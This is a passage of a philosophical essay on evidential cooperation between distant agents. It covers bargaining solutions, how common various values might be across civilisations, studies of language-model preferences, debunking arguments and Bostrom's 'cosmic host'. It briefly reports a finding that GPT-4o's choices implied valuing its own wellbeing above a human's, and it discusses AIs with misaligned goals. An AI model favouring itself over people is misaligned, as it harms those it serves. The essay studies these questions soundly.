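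Treutlein also asks whether agents could reasonably expect one another to follow such a deal. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing her action while the others keep theirs fixed. If utilities add up across places, everyone in such an equilibrium pursues her own values. He therefore uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions that allows those actions to be correlated. Each player judges an action by what she would expect the others to do if she took it, and no alternative is better by that standard than an action she might actually take.

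For example, suppose each agent can produce either 2 units for each of two value systems or 3 units for her own and none for the other. Every other agent is equally likely to hold either value system, and they all choose alike. With one other agent, each expects 4 units for her own value system if they cooperate and 4.5 if they act selfishly, so they act selfishly. With ten others, each expects 22 units if they cooperate and 18 if they don't, so universal cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium.

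Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every agent as a Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. This includes the Nash bargaining solution, provided that the disagreement point is the outcome in which everyone pursues their own values, but it also includes a vast number of other deals. So agents could consistently believe that others will follow the Nash solution, but they still need the argument about focal points as a reason to believe this rather than something else.

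### What uncertainty does to the gains

So far we have assumed that each agent knows what the others want. In Treutlein's full model, each agent knows only her own type (her values and opportunities) and assigns probabilities to the others' types. As before, she weighs what she expects to gain from agents of other types against what she expects to lose when agents of her own type also compromise.

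How an agent should act under an impartial compromise also depends on how likely she thinks other agents are to share her values. Suppose there are two value systems, and each agent thinks that any other agent has a 75% chance of sharing her values. If she produces a unit for her own values, she adds 0.75 to what agents with those values expect, because that is the chance they assign to meeting someone like her. A unit for the other values adds only 0.25 to what their holders expect. So even if the compromise gives both value systems equal weight, she should favour her own, counting a benefit to them three times as much as a benefit to the others.

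Treutlein argues that doubting whether other agents reason in the same way has the same effect as thinking they are less likely to exist. Weak correlation with agents who have other values would therefore reduce how much an agent does for them, as in Finnveden's formula.

How quickly the gains shrink depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table uses Treutlein's formulas for two equally common value systems whose holders have equal resources. It shows how much higher agents' expected utility is under the Nash solution than if they all pursued only their own values. In the middle column, utility grows with the square root of the resources invested. In the last column, it grows with their logarithm, and each agent has a billion units of resources.

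| Chance that another agent holds the other values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With square-root returns, the gains fall faster than the probability. Stuart Armstrong, who has written a series of posts on trade between agents who never interact, calls this a "double decrease". If the probability is 10%, our chooser expects that only one agent in ten could help her by compromising. That agent thinks her values are equally unlikely, so he spends only about 1% of his resources on them. With logarithmic returns, he spends 10%. Even a small share of a billion units is then worth a lot to her, because the first few units matter most.

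If returns don't diminish at all, this source of gains disappears. A total utilitarian who can keep filling planets with happy people values each new planet as much as the last. She can still benefit from ECL, but only if other agents can advance her values with fewer resources than they need to advance their own.

The model also assumes that all agents start from the same probabilities and know that the others do too. Treutlein considers this unrealistic and isn't sure how much of the analysis would hold without it. He also leaves out the possibility that agents choose different bargaining solutions, which would waste some of the gains even if they all meant to cooperate.

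### Which value systems to include

A compromise can also fail because some of its members would do better without the others. Treutlein describes three agents who would each get 3 units on their own. Two can help everyone, but the third can do very little for the other two. The Nash solution gives the two helpful agents 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third contributes nothing. The two helpful agents could get 5 each by leaving and cooperating only with each other.

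When each agent's utilities add up across places, there is always a division that no group could improve on by leaving. This holds at least if the group expects the agents it leaves behind to make whichever mutually beneficial deals are worst for the group. But such a division may leave an agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated, as happens to Kim when Ann and Ben cooperate without her.

The pair's reason for leaving depends on knowing which positions they occupy. If the units are comparable, someone who might be any of the three would expect about 4.8 units from the Nash solution and 4.3 if the pair left. As with the cake maker, excluding agents who can't contribute looks better after the positions are known than before.

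Gloor's CLR post offers a more practical reason to limit membership. Each value system our chooser includes brings more agents whose decisions she can influence, but those agents divide their attention among all the members' values, so each addition reduces the share that the others receive. Finding out which value system she is best placed to help also takes much less time with three candidates than with three hundred. In Gloor's view, the gains come from shared priorities and from differences in what agents do well, and the number of participants adds nothing by itself. He therefore rejects the wager that ECL deserves extra weight because so many agents would be involved.

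If thinking took no time, the most inclusive compromise would be the best one, since it would never miss an opportunity to cooperate. Gloor recommends that people with limited time cooperate mainly with values they already know from Earth. They understand these values best, and a policy of helping familiar values is evidence that distant civilisations will also help the values familiar to them. Our chooser then relies on some of those civilisations being familiar with values like hers. This is more plausible for a simple value system such as utilitarianism than for one that depends on the accidents of human history.

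Gloor also worries that people will take the shortcut of supporting whatever benefits the most value systems. If everyone does this, value systems that are unusual or hard to help may never benefit, and their holders will have no reason to cooperate. He suggests that people occasionally pick an unfamiliar value system at random, with a probability that reflects how common it is, and spend time working out what would help it. Someone who draws a rare one will soon know more about it than almost anyone else, so she will be unusually well placed to help. But she has to accept the result, because if she would draw again whenever it was inconvenient, she can expect agents elsewhere to do the same when they draw her own value system.

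## Which values are common, and whether that counts in their favour

Gloor suggests drawing a value system at random in proportion to how common it is. To do this, our chooser needs some idea of how common each one is. The example stipulated that many agents hold C's values. With a real AI, she would have to estimate how common its values are, even though nobody has ever observed a distant agent.

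### Guessing what distant agents want

Oesterheld describes two ways to estimate which values are common across the universe. One is to treat humans as a sample, especially the few who already accept evidential cooperation. The other is to study the processes that give agents their values, such as biological and cultural evolution, and predict what they would produce on other planets. The first method has a sample of only one planet. The second would be enough in principle, but it is very hard to carry out, and it is easy to end up with just-so stories about why some human habit must be universal. He suggests starting with human values and asking whether evolution tends to favour each one or whether it is an accident.

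Surveys of people who accept this kind of reasoning are not much help. On LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, members favoured the evidential answer to Newcomb's problem (a standard test of whether someone counts non-causal connections) by about ten to one in 2012 and 2013. They were also overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. But a survey of professional philosophers found very weak correlations between their answers to the problem and their other views, none above 0.15 among those Oesterheld lists, so the forum's politics may come from its history. Early adopters of such reasoning can also be atypical, as computer users were in 1970.

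People may want different things for places they will never see than for their own society. Oesterheld cites experiments in which Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 if, for example, marijuana were legal or there were many more atheists. People expected a more atheist society to be more competent but less friendly. They tended to support a change today if they thought it would make people more caring and moral, while its expected effects on competence or crime mattered much less. If distant agents are similar, many of them may care more about whether the inhabitants of our galaxy are kind than about how much mathematics they know. But the participants may have valued kindness because it makes people happier. People also disagree about what makes someone moral, as a devout Jain and a devout Salafist would. Oesterheld treats the result only as an illustration.

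Evolution will often lead creatures that live in groups and return favours to care about others who do the same, so he is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials want at least some other agents to get what they want. He is even more confident that they care less than we do about the Bible or the United States. But counting a value's supporters can mislead if it also has opponents. Many people like Marxism and many dislike it, so adding up everyone's preferences might not favour it, whereas mathematical knowledge probably has fewer opponents.

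Prevalence depends on resources, so it also depends on which civilisations expand. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 essay surveying the relevant astrobiology, describes two opposing views on expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even a civilisation that had decided against expansion would contain splinter groups, which could launch their own missions once the cost fell far enough. Haqq-Misra and Baum doubt that any civilisation could keep expanding exponentially, given the limits on energy and materials and the difficulty of coordinating across light years. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, expansionist values will be much more prevalent than their share among young civilisations would suggest.

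### Whether simple values recur

AIs, rather than the species that built them, may control much of the universe. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld names their creators' values and technical abilities as two influences on what such AIs want. If evolved values are complicated, many civilisations may fail to transfer them and end up with AIs that pursue a simple approximation. This suggests that simple values might be more common than complex ones, because civilisations with different values could arrive at the same approximation.

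A toy calculation shows when this would be true. It treats a goal as a series of yes-or-no choices and assumes that each civilisation makes each choice independently, with the same chance of matching a given goal. The table gives the share of civilisations that would end up with exactly that goal.

| Chance of matching each choice | Goal with 10 choices | Goal with 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
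| 90% | 35% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the choices are accidents, as in the first row, a complex goal almost never recurs. If evolution or engineering pushes strongly in one direction, even a complex goal can be common. The table also covers only exact matches, but agents who agree on 90 of 100 choices might be quite happy with each other's worlds, unless their values are as fragile as Yudkowsky fears.

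Simplicity alone doesn't make a goal common, because there are so many simple goals. R's universe of green triangles takes four words to describe, and so does a universe of blue squares. If failed attempts at alignment scattered AIs evenly over a thousand such goals, only a thousandth of the AIs would have each one. But Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, points out that the failures might not scatter. We understand the mechanisms so poorly that almost every failure in every civilisation might produce an AI with the same misaligned goal. That goal could then be among the most common in the universe even if no evolved creature had ever wanted it.

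### What competition might favour

Competition could also make values recur. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued this in a December 2025 talk, responding to the fear that competition among vast numbers of AIs would eliminate everything except the drive to grow and reproduce. Plankton have competed for sunlight in a nearly uniform ocean for a very long time, he says, and no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, so many species survive.

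He thinks competition also produces much of what we call human values. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight alone, so affection and loyalty are an advantage. Anger and envy motivate people to punish cheats, and curiosity makes learners explore. Many mammals seem to have versions of all these drives. Ideals such as justice and charity came later, as societies put the same lessons into words so they could teach them. Societies of AIs might therefore invent something similar.

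Millidge says this requires agents to have roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, some memory of who did what, and enough communication to negotiate. They must also lack the computing power to calculate in each case whether cheating would benefit them, because otherwise they would have no use for a general rule against it. AIs may not meet these conditions. One AI could become stronger than all the others together, or AIs could merge instead of trading. AIs that each have a single goal would also have much less to trade than humans, who want many things at different times.

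The argument is more useful for predicting how agents treat one another than what they ultimately want. Curiosity might lead competing AIs to learn a lot of mathematics, but they could regard it as a tool and not want to fill a galaxy with it. The argument also gives little evidence about the values of an AI that already controls its whole region, because that AI has no competitors of equal power. This matters because such AIs may own a large share of the universe.

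### What language models prefer

The AIs we can study are language models, and their preferences seem to grow more alike as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position, then fitted a utility to every outcome.

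Their statistical model treats the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difference between the means equals the square root in the denominator, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

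Mazeika and colleagues tested for convergence by measuring the cosine similarity between every pair of models' lists of utilities. This measure is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had utilities more similar to one another's, and the spread of utilities among models with neighbouring scores fell as scores rose. The pattern held across model families. Most of the models also clustered together politically in their preferences over 150 proposals for American policy.

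Part of this trend could be an artefact of cleaner measurement. Weaker models answer less consistently, and this noise makes their preferences look less alike than they are. If two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.8, the measured correlation will be about 0.4 when half the variance in each set of measured utilities is noise, and 0.72 when only a tenth is.

Other tests have found larger differences between models. *What can we say about the cosmic host* and its follow-up, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, describe 30 moral dilemmas, each with three possible answers. One answer protects human welfare, another reduces suffering, and the third follows the presumed wishes of advanced civilisations elsewhere. GPT-5.1 mostly chose to reduce suffering, while Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare. Almost every model ranked the distant civilisations' wishes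 last, but Google's Gemini models did not.

The tester then gave the models written principles to follow, drafted by a simulated parliament of six ethical delegates, one of which represented norms that distant civilisations might share. When that delegate's weight was set to 90%, Gemini's answers shifted towards the distant civilisations more than those of any other proprietary model, Claude Opus 4.6's hardly changed, and GPT-5.1's shifted slightly the other way. Language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories, so the answers may partly reflect how each model handles familiar plots.

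The models agree more on easier questions. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), an informal check, asked seven models, in ten configurations, how best to give money and which jobs are morally best. The answers resembled the advice of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Models can agree that one should help others effectively and still disagree when human welfare conflicts with something else.

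Even if the models agreed perfectly, we would learn very little about AIs elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models are similar because they were trained on overlapping data, which humans wrote. If so, the 23 models are not independent observations. If the correlation between any two were 0.8, they would carry about as much information about AIs in general as 1.2 independent models. AIs built elsewhere could have quite different preferences, though they might resemble their own creators as closely as ours resemble us. The findings therefore somewhat support Oesterheld's view that creators' values influence those of their AIs, but they don't support the idea that all AIs end up wanting the same thing.

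The models also did not converge on anything obviously admirable. In the same study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If other models shared these preferences, nobody would take their agreement as a sign that the preferences were correct.

### Whether agreement is evidence

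Our chooser might still treat agreement among civilisations that had never been in contact as evidence for a view. Suppose she has 1% credence that mathematical knowledge is good in itself, then learns that 60% of civilisations believe it is. If many agents thought carefully and reached this view independently, perhaps the best explanation is that it is correct, just as when many independent measurements agree, the best explanation is usually that they are accurate.

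Bayes' theorem says how far she should change her mind. Her odds on the view after learning the evidence are her earlier odds multiplied by

P(evidence if the view is right) / P(evidence if the view is wrong)

Everything depends on why the civilisations hold the view. The table starts from her 1% credence and compares three answers.

| Why civilisations hold the view | Credence if 60 of 100 hold it | Credence if 600 of 1,000 hold it |
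|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently, with a 60% chance of accepting it if it is right and 50% if it is wrong | 7% | over 99.99% |
| 60% would accept it whether or not it is right | 1% | 1% |
| Some shared influence sets the rate, and a rate near 60% is twice as likely if the view is right | about 2% | about 2% |

In the first row, civilisations have a tiny tendency to favour the truth, so agreement among enough of them is overwhelming evidence. In the third row, more civilisations only let her estimate the rate more precisely, and even a trillion of them couldn't raise her credence much above 2%.

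Creatures too far apart to copy each other's values can still share errors. Two students who have never met will give the same wrong answer if they learned from the same misprinted textbook. Evolved creatures on different planets have faced similar problems, such as finding food, raising young and dealing with cheats, and any bias that helps with those problems could turn up almost everywhere. Oesterheld's second method for estimating distant values relies on these shared pressures. If our chooser concludes that a value is common because evolution favours it, she has explained its popularity without assuming that it is correct. Her evidence is a theory about evolution rather than observations of aliens, and she would need a further premise to argue from that theory to the value's correctness.

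The agents must also have reflected on their values, and prevalence doesn't measure that. An AI that controls a thousand galaxies and has never questioned its goal makes that goal much more common without providing any evidence that it's correct. Even an AI that has studied ethics thoroughly might not let its conclusions affect its goal. It could be convinced that happiness is good and go on making green triangles. If so, our chooser should want to know what distant agents believe about morality, and not only what they pursue.

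Bostrom mentions the old idea that sufficiently enlightened individuals converge on the same preferences. He also thinks that technologically advanced societies, with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves, might be drawn towards shared values. He considers the lack of convergence among human societies only weak evidence against this, because our technology is about to change so much. *What can we say about the cosmic host* is more sceptical about convergence. Octopuses behave in ways that suit their surroundings very well without, as far as we know, having moral concepts, and aliens could likewise be brilliant without them. The essay also cites Gallow, who modelled agents with randomly chosen preferences and found only weak tendencies towards shared subgoals, let alone shared ultimate goals.

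Finally, agreement can be evidence of moral truths only if those truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they don't, our chooser might still learn something about herself from agreement. For example, if creatures much like her keep coming to value mathematics after long reflection, she has some reason to expect that she would too. For this purpose, she would learn more from agreement among a few civilisations that resemble ours than from agreement among a great many that don't.

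### Values that would spread anyway

The second row of the table is an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it. People who make debunking arguments reason the same way about values. They claim that natural selection shaped our values and doesn't track moral truth, so we have no justification for them.

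Agreement across planets is not evidence for a value if the same cause would produce that value on every planet whether or not it was correct. A species whose members cared nothing for their young would soon die out, so devotion to offspring would be widespread among evolved creatures even if it had no moral importance. Learning that aliens share this value therefore gives the chooser no reason to raise her credence in it. It gives her no reason to lower her credence either, since a value that helps its holders survive can also be correct.

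Some of these arguments apply to all our values. Sharon Street argues that our values are extremely unlikely to match moral truths, because selection influenced them so heavily and would not have favoured knowledge of those truths. Other arguments apply only to some values. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Selection explains very well why we look after ourselves, but much less well why anyone would care as much about a distant stranger.

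A value's spread is harder to explain away if the value made its holders less successful. If impartial benevolence turned up on many planets despite selection against it, our chooser should count that in its favour. But Millidge's argument weakens even this case, because broad kindness may make groups stronger, and selection may then favour it too, at least towards anyone who might one day be an ally. The clearest evidence would be widespread concern for creatures that could never repay it.

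Dale and Saad describe debunking arguments as extremely controversial. One common objection is that they would undermine too many of our other beliefs, since selection also shaped how we form those. Debunking can still be a problem even if moral truth isn't objective. Suppose that moral facts are whatever our own attitudes would settle on after full and informed reflection. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up this belief once she learned how evolution had produced it, in which case the belief would be mistaken by her own standards.

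The argument applies to AIs with little change. A misaligned AI's goal may come from a flaw in its training, and a flaw that many civilisations repeat is no better a guide to moral truth than natural selection is. So if C's values are common because AI projects tend to go wrong in the same way, their popularity should not change her 1% credence.

### Deferring to cosmic norms

Bostrom gives reasons for respecting widespread values, and not all of these reasons depend on the values being true. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful agents whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos as a whole. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. If such agents exist, they may have developed norms through convergence, direct contact, or predicting one another's choices. Bostrom argues that we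 would have reason to respect these norms and to build AI that respects them.

Some of his reasons are prudential, because what happens to us may depend on whether we comply. He also suggests that morality might partly consist of such norms, or that we might owe the host ordinary consideration. If several people sharing your sleeping compartment on a train want the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even though you are strong enough to close it. A visitor to someone's house has a similar reason to follow rules she finds odd.

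Bostrom's remaining reason is the one our chooser has just been testing: if moral truth is independent of what anyone wants, there is no obvious reason why one species with a troubled history would be better at finding it than the average member of the host, which far surpasses us in almost every other field. He concedes that, without direct communication, our own moral thinking may be our only access to the host's opinions. He still considers it useful to ask how a dispute would look to observers with a different evolutionary history, and he mentions saving resources until we can learn what the host thinks.

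*What can we say about the cosmic host* sets out the five assumptions behind this. Distant agents must be rational in some recognisable sense, able to coordinate, and interested in what happens far away. Their preferences must give us reasons to act, and an advanced AI must be able to discover them. If each assumption is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. Some civilisations might also prefer to hide, leave others alone, or save their energy until the universe is colder.

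A different argument starts from what agents could agree on by reasoning about one another. Its proponents call the result *acausal normalcy*. They hold that a civilisation should ask which norms almost any agent would support after considering what everyone else would support, rather than seek a bargain with one particular distant partner. How common a norm is then helps determine whether it is normative, because a common norm is a natural focal point. On this view, moral philosophers have been doing something like this for centuries, though few would describe it that way.

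The reasoning sounds circular, but logic allows for it. Let x be the statement that everyone upholds a certain norm, and write □x for "there is a proof of x". A result called Payor's Lemma shows that if one can prove

□(□x → x) → x

then one can prove x. In words, suppose that people will uphold the norm as soon as they can prove that a proof of their upholding it would lead them to uphold it. Then they will uphold it, and the proof takes only six lines. The lemma doesn't tell us whether distant agents are actually disposed to support a norm on this condition, or which norm they would consider.

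The proposed candidates are mostly norms about getting consent from whoever is on the other side of a boundary, such as a skin, a fence or a national border, before crossing it. "Ask before entering my home" seems more likely to be a cosmic norm than "follow this season's fashions", because any agent has to keep itself distinct from its surroundings to exist. By the same reasoning, aliens should ask before visiting Earth. The proponents don't expect such norms to constrain AIs automatically, since people often break norms they know well.

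This means neither C nor R gains an advantage from its ultimate goal. Norms about consent concern how an agent pursues its goal, and an AI devoted to mathematics could violate them as easily as one devoted to triangles. Bostrom similarly thinks that the host would plausibly care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what its goals are.

### The many and the powerful

A norm can be "widely held" because it has many supporters or because it has powerful ones. Bostrom lists several ways the host might count votes, including one per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of free energy. He warns against insisting on whichever seems fairest to us, and allows that cosmic norms may simply reflect the preferences of those with the most power.

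Whether the chooser should count civilisations or resources depends on why she is deferring. If she wants evidence of what is right, she should count independent civilisations and ignore their resources. Ten thousand small civilisations that value mathematics would then outweigh one that has filled a million galaxies with AIs that make paperclips. If she is worried about what a stronger party might do to her, the paperclip makers matter far more.

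The consideration we owe fellow passengers doesn't favour the powerful either. In Bostrom's train, the strong passenger gives way. *What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes a norm, which several parties uphold because they expect one another to comply, from domination, in which one party can impose a rule while giving up almost nothing. If the paperclip makers' preferences prevail only because nobody can resist them, she may have a prudential reason to go along with them, but hardly a moral one.

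## Whether common values should outweigh rare ones

If agreement among distant civilisations is weak evidence of what is right, the main remaining reason to favour C is cooperation. Many of the agents whose help the chooser hopes for may hold C's values, so promoting those values could be a good way to take part in ECL. But her own values may be rare, and if she helps only common values, agents who reason as she does will probably ignore hers.

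### What counts as common

A value can be common by one count and rare by another. Suppose 900 agents want mathematics and 100 want green triangles. Each triangle lover controls five times as many resources as each mathematics lover. Only 10% of the mathematics lovers would cooperate with distant agents, compared with 60% of the triangle lovers. Our chooser also has twice as much acausal influence over a cooperating mathematics lover as over a cooperating triangle lover. These invented numbers give the following shares.

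| What we count | Mathematics | Triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 90% | 10% |
| Resources (prevalence) | 64% | 36% |
| Resources of cooperators | 23% | 77% |
| Resources of cooperators, weighted by her influence | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The last row is the relevant one for cooperation. Oesterheld notes that some civilisations may destroy themselves before they can shape their surroundings, and others may choose not to colonise space, so their values deserve less weight than a simple count of civilisations would give them. He also leaves open whether cooperators would form clusters of strongly correlated agents. If they do, she should mainly consider how common a value is within her own cluster.

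As the case of Marxism showed, she should also subtract a value's opponents from its supporters. If everyone feels equally strongly, a value with 40% in favour and 39% against has the same net support as one with 1% in favour and nobody against. One of Oesterheld's rules of thumb is that when an issue divides cooperators about equally, none of them should act on it. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggested that charities for and against gun control could agree to redirect some of their opposing spending to a cause they both support.

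The weight a value gets shouldn't depend on how finely we divide values either. If every value system had one vote, the mathematics lovers could double their influence by splitting into two schools that wanted the same thing. Treutlein avoids this with a version of the Nash bargaining solution adapted from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Before multiplying the gains together, he raises each type's gain to the power of the probability that an agent is of that type. The two schools together then count for exactly as much as the undivided group. This is a good reason to let numbers matter, because the result of a rule that ignores how common values are depends on where we draw the lines between them.

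In an infinite universe, infinitely many civilisations could hold C's values and infinitely many could hold R's. Suppose every tenth civilisation holds R's values and the rest hold C's. We could still pair each holder of C's values with a holder of R's and leave nobody out, so in that sense neither set of values is more common. To get a 90% share for C's values, we can measure their share among civilisations within some distance of a point and see what it approaches as the distance grows. This works if civilisations are spread fairly evenly through a single space. But the answer depends on the order in which we count. If we list the same civilisations as one C, one R, one C, one R and so on, we get 50%. Distance provides a natural order within one universe, but there is no obvious order for universes that have no spatial relation to one another.

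Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents, although he thinks a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. He expects his conclusions to hold under the correct way of handling infinite value, whatever that is. He is more worried that there may be a continuous range of value systems. The share of agents who hold *exactly* C's values could then be zero, just as hardly anyone is exactly 170 centimetres tall. We would have to group similar values, and how common C's values were would depend on how broad we made the group.

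### The case for shared concerns

Oesterheld's argument for universalist values has the same form as the case of the million galaxy owners. People who share a few concerns, such as justice and welfare, can all gain by moving resources from the concerns they don't share to the ones they do.

Suppose 100 agents each care half about justice everywhere and half about a tradition of their own. Each has one unit of resources. If they all support their own traditions, each agent gets half a unit of value. If they all promote justice, each gets 50 units. Together, the traditions have as much weight as justice in an impartial compromise, but a single act can usually support only one tradition, while an act that promotes justice benefits everyone.

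Oesterheld concludes that it may be good to spread universalist values. He uses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's division of morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and recommends promoting the first two. Outsiders gain nothing from our loyalties and may dislike them. American social conservatives, for example, tend to dislike loyalty to Islamic authorities even more than liberals do.

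But the distinction is a matter of degree. Progressives and libertarians both value fairness, but progressives may consider inequality unfair, while libertarians may object to redistribution as unfair. A Christian conservative might approve of children obeying their parents even if the parents are Muslims or extraterrestrials. Many people also want other cultures to preserve their heritage, though few would defend human sacrifice for the sake of tradition.

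Oesterheld considers the argument weaker than it first appears. It assumes that an agent's values are a simple weighted sum of shared and unshared concerns, but many people care almost entirely about their own wellbeing until they reach a certain level of comfort. They would want to secure that level before giving anything to justice. Other agents may have no shared concerns at all. If one of the 100 agents cared only about her tradition, she would get one unit by supporting it and nothing if everyone promoted justice, so a compromise that moved all resources to shared concerns would make her worse off.

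### Suffering and complex visions of the future

Finnveden suggests a case in which this might change someone's priorities. Some people think that suffering is enough to make a future bad, but that a good future has to get many complicated and peculiarly human things right. He cites Yudkowsky, who prefers that beings capable of pain not feel it, but says that the happiness he values highly is more complicated. Many more aliens may share such a person's concern about suffering than share their vision of a good future.

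When she acts on either concern, agents elsewhere who share it become more likely to act on it too. Under Finnveden's rule, her influence is proportional to the number of agents who share the concern, weighted by their power, times the average correlation between their decisions and hers. In his example, ten times as many agents share her view of suffering as share her vision of a good future, but their decisions correlate only half as strongly with hers. This makes work on suffering 10 × ½ = 5 times as valuable, relative to work on her vision, as it would otherwise have been.

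This doesn't necessarily make suffering her priority. If she previously thought work on her vision was twenty times as valuable as work on suffering, it is still four times as valuable. The strength of the correlation matters as much as the number of agents. If the agents who shared her concern about suffering correlated only a tenth as strongly with her, their greater number would make no difference.

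The two factors probably pull in opposite directions, because the more widely agents share a concern, the less they tend to have in common otherwise. Suppose 100 agents share her vision, and her influence over each is 0.01. Another 900 share only her concern about suffering, and her influence over each is 0.001. Ten times as many agents share the concern as share the vision, but her total influence is 1.9 through the concern and 1 through the vision. If she used the smaller group's average correlation for the larger group, she would overestimate the advantage by a factor of more than five.

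Finnveden says he has thought about this implication less than any other on his list. The mechanism seems sound for a person who already cares about both common and rare values, because she benefits whenever other agents work on either.

Our chooser, however, cares about neither mathematics nor triangles. If her choice to promote C makes a million other agents promote it too, that is worth nothing to her in itself. She gains only if the policy behind her choice also leads some agents to promote *her* values, so she has to ask what would happen to common and rare values if many agents followed the same policy.

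### Ninety holders and ten

In this example, which is purely for illustration, ninety agents hold C's values and ten hold R's. Each agent has one opportunity to act. In each group, half of the agents can produce either 2 units of C or 1 unit of R, and the other half can produce either 1 unit of C or 2 units of R. The holders of each value care about its total amount, wherever it is.

| Policy | Total C | Total R |
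|---|---|---|
| Everyone promotes their own values | 135 | 15 |
| Everyone gives C and R equal weight | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone weights C and R by their holders, 9 to 1 | 150 | 0 |
| C gets every opportunity that suits it and 80% of the rest | 140 | 20 |

With equal weights, each opportunity goes to the goal it suits better. This produces the largest combined total, but C's holders have no reason to agree to it, because they end up with 35 units less than if they had ignored R altogether.

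Weighting by numbers has the opposite problem. When an agent can produce 1 unit of C or 2 units of R, producing C scores 9 and producing R scores 2, so agents never produce R, and its holders would do better on their own.

Under the last policy, each side gains a net 5 units of its own value. R's holders use their five opportunities that suit C to promote C, giving up 5 units of R to produce 10 of C. In return, C's holders use five of their 45 opportunities that suit R to promote R, giving up 5 units of C to produce 10 of R.

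The weights that support this outcome are 2 to 1 in C's favour. At that ratio, 1 unit of C is worth the same as 2 units of R, so the weights don't determine what an agent should do with an opportunity that suits R. The agents have to break these ties by some other rule, such as choosing C with a probability of 80%. If C's weight were slightly higher, C would get everything, and if it were slightly lower, C and R would get 100 units each.

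The common value therefore outweighs the rare one, but only by 2 to 1, although its holders outnumber the rare value's by 9 to 1. The 2 to 1 ratio comes from the opportunities. If the opportunities that suit R could produce 3 units of it instead of 2, the ratio would be 3 to 1 with the same ninety and ten agents.

The number of holders on each side affects the result in two other ways. First, it determines whether both sides gain from equal weights, which they do as long as C's holders make up less than two-thirds of the total. If C had 60 holders and R had 40, for example, they would produce 90 and 60 units on their own, and both would do better with equal weights. Second, it limits how the ties can be split. With 90 holders for C and 10 for R, both sides gain if C gets between 70% and 85% of the opportunities that suit R. The ordinary Nash solution would give C 77.5%. Treutlein's version,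 which takes the number of holders into account, would give C 83.5%, leaving R's holders only 1.5 units better off than on their own.

### When one's own values are rare

Suppose our chooser is one of the ten who hold R's values. If she supports weighting by numbers, she has evidence that others will too, and her values get nothing. She should stay out, and so should the other nine. C's holders then get 135 units instead of the 140 they could have had by offering R's holders a better deal, so the majority also loses by ignoring rare values.

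However, they lose less than 4% in this example, and they would hardly notice the loss if only one agent in a million held R's values. But rare values may be important collectively. If half of all agents hold some rare value or other, a policy of ignoring rare values gives half of the potential cooperators a reason to stay out, even though the loss of any single group would matter little.

The chooser might be tempted to pick whichever policy suits her own position, a mistake that two imaginary groups make in Gloor's CLR post. The Straightforwardists have priorities that most other value systems share. They expect to benefit if everyone thinks crudely about cooperation and does what helps the most value systems, so they do this themselves. The Complicatedists have unusual priorities and worry that others will overlook those priorities, so they pay special attention to an even more obscure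 value system, Supercomplicatedism.

Both groups assume that agents in the opposite position will reason as they do. But a choice made because it suits one's own position is poor evidence of what agents in the opposite position will choose, as with the beggar and the millionaire. Gloor concludes that both groups need a procedure that benefits their value systems equally, in proportion to how common and powerful the agents who hold each one are.

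A procedure that is fair in theory can still fail in practice. Gloor also imagines Complicatedists who work only on a project that most value systems like, trusting that someone better placed will help Complicatedism. If even they never look for ways to help unusual values, they can hardly expect the Straightforwardists to do so. He thinks they should work on the popular project only if they are better suited to it than to helping a rare value. Oesterheld adds that a value system may have little effect on our decisions even if we give it a high weight, because we don't know what its holders want. This is probably a bigger problem for rare values.

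Someone who doesn't know whether her values are common or rare can choose a policy more impartially. She can still have values, as long as she is unsure whether they have 90 holders or 10. The table shows how many units of her own value she should expect.

| Policy | 90% chance that hers are the common values | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone promotes their own values | 123 | 75 |
| Equal weights | 100 | 100 |
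| Weights of 9 to 1 | 135 | 75 |
| C gets every opportunity that suits it and 80% of the rest | 128 | 80 |

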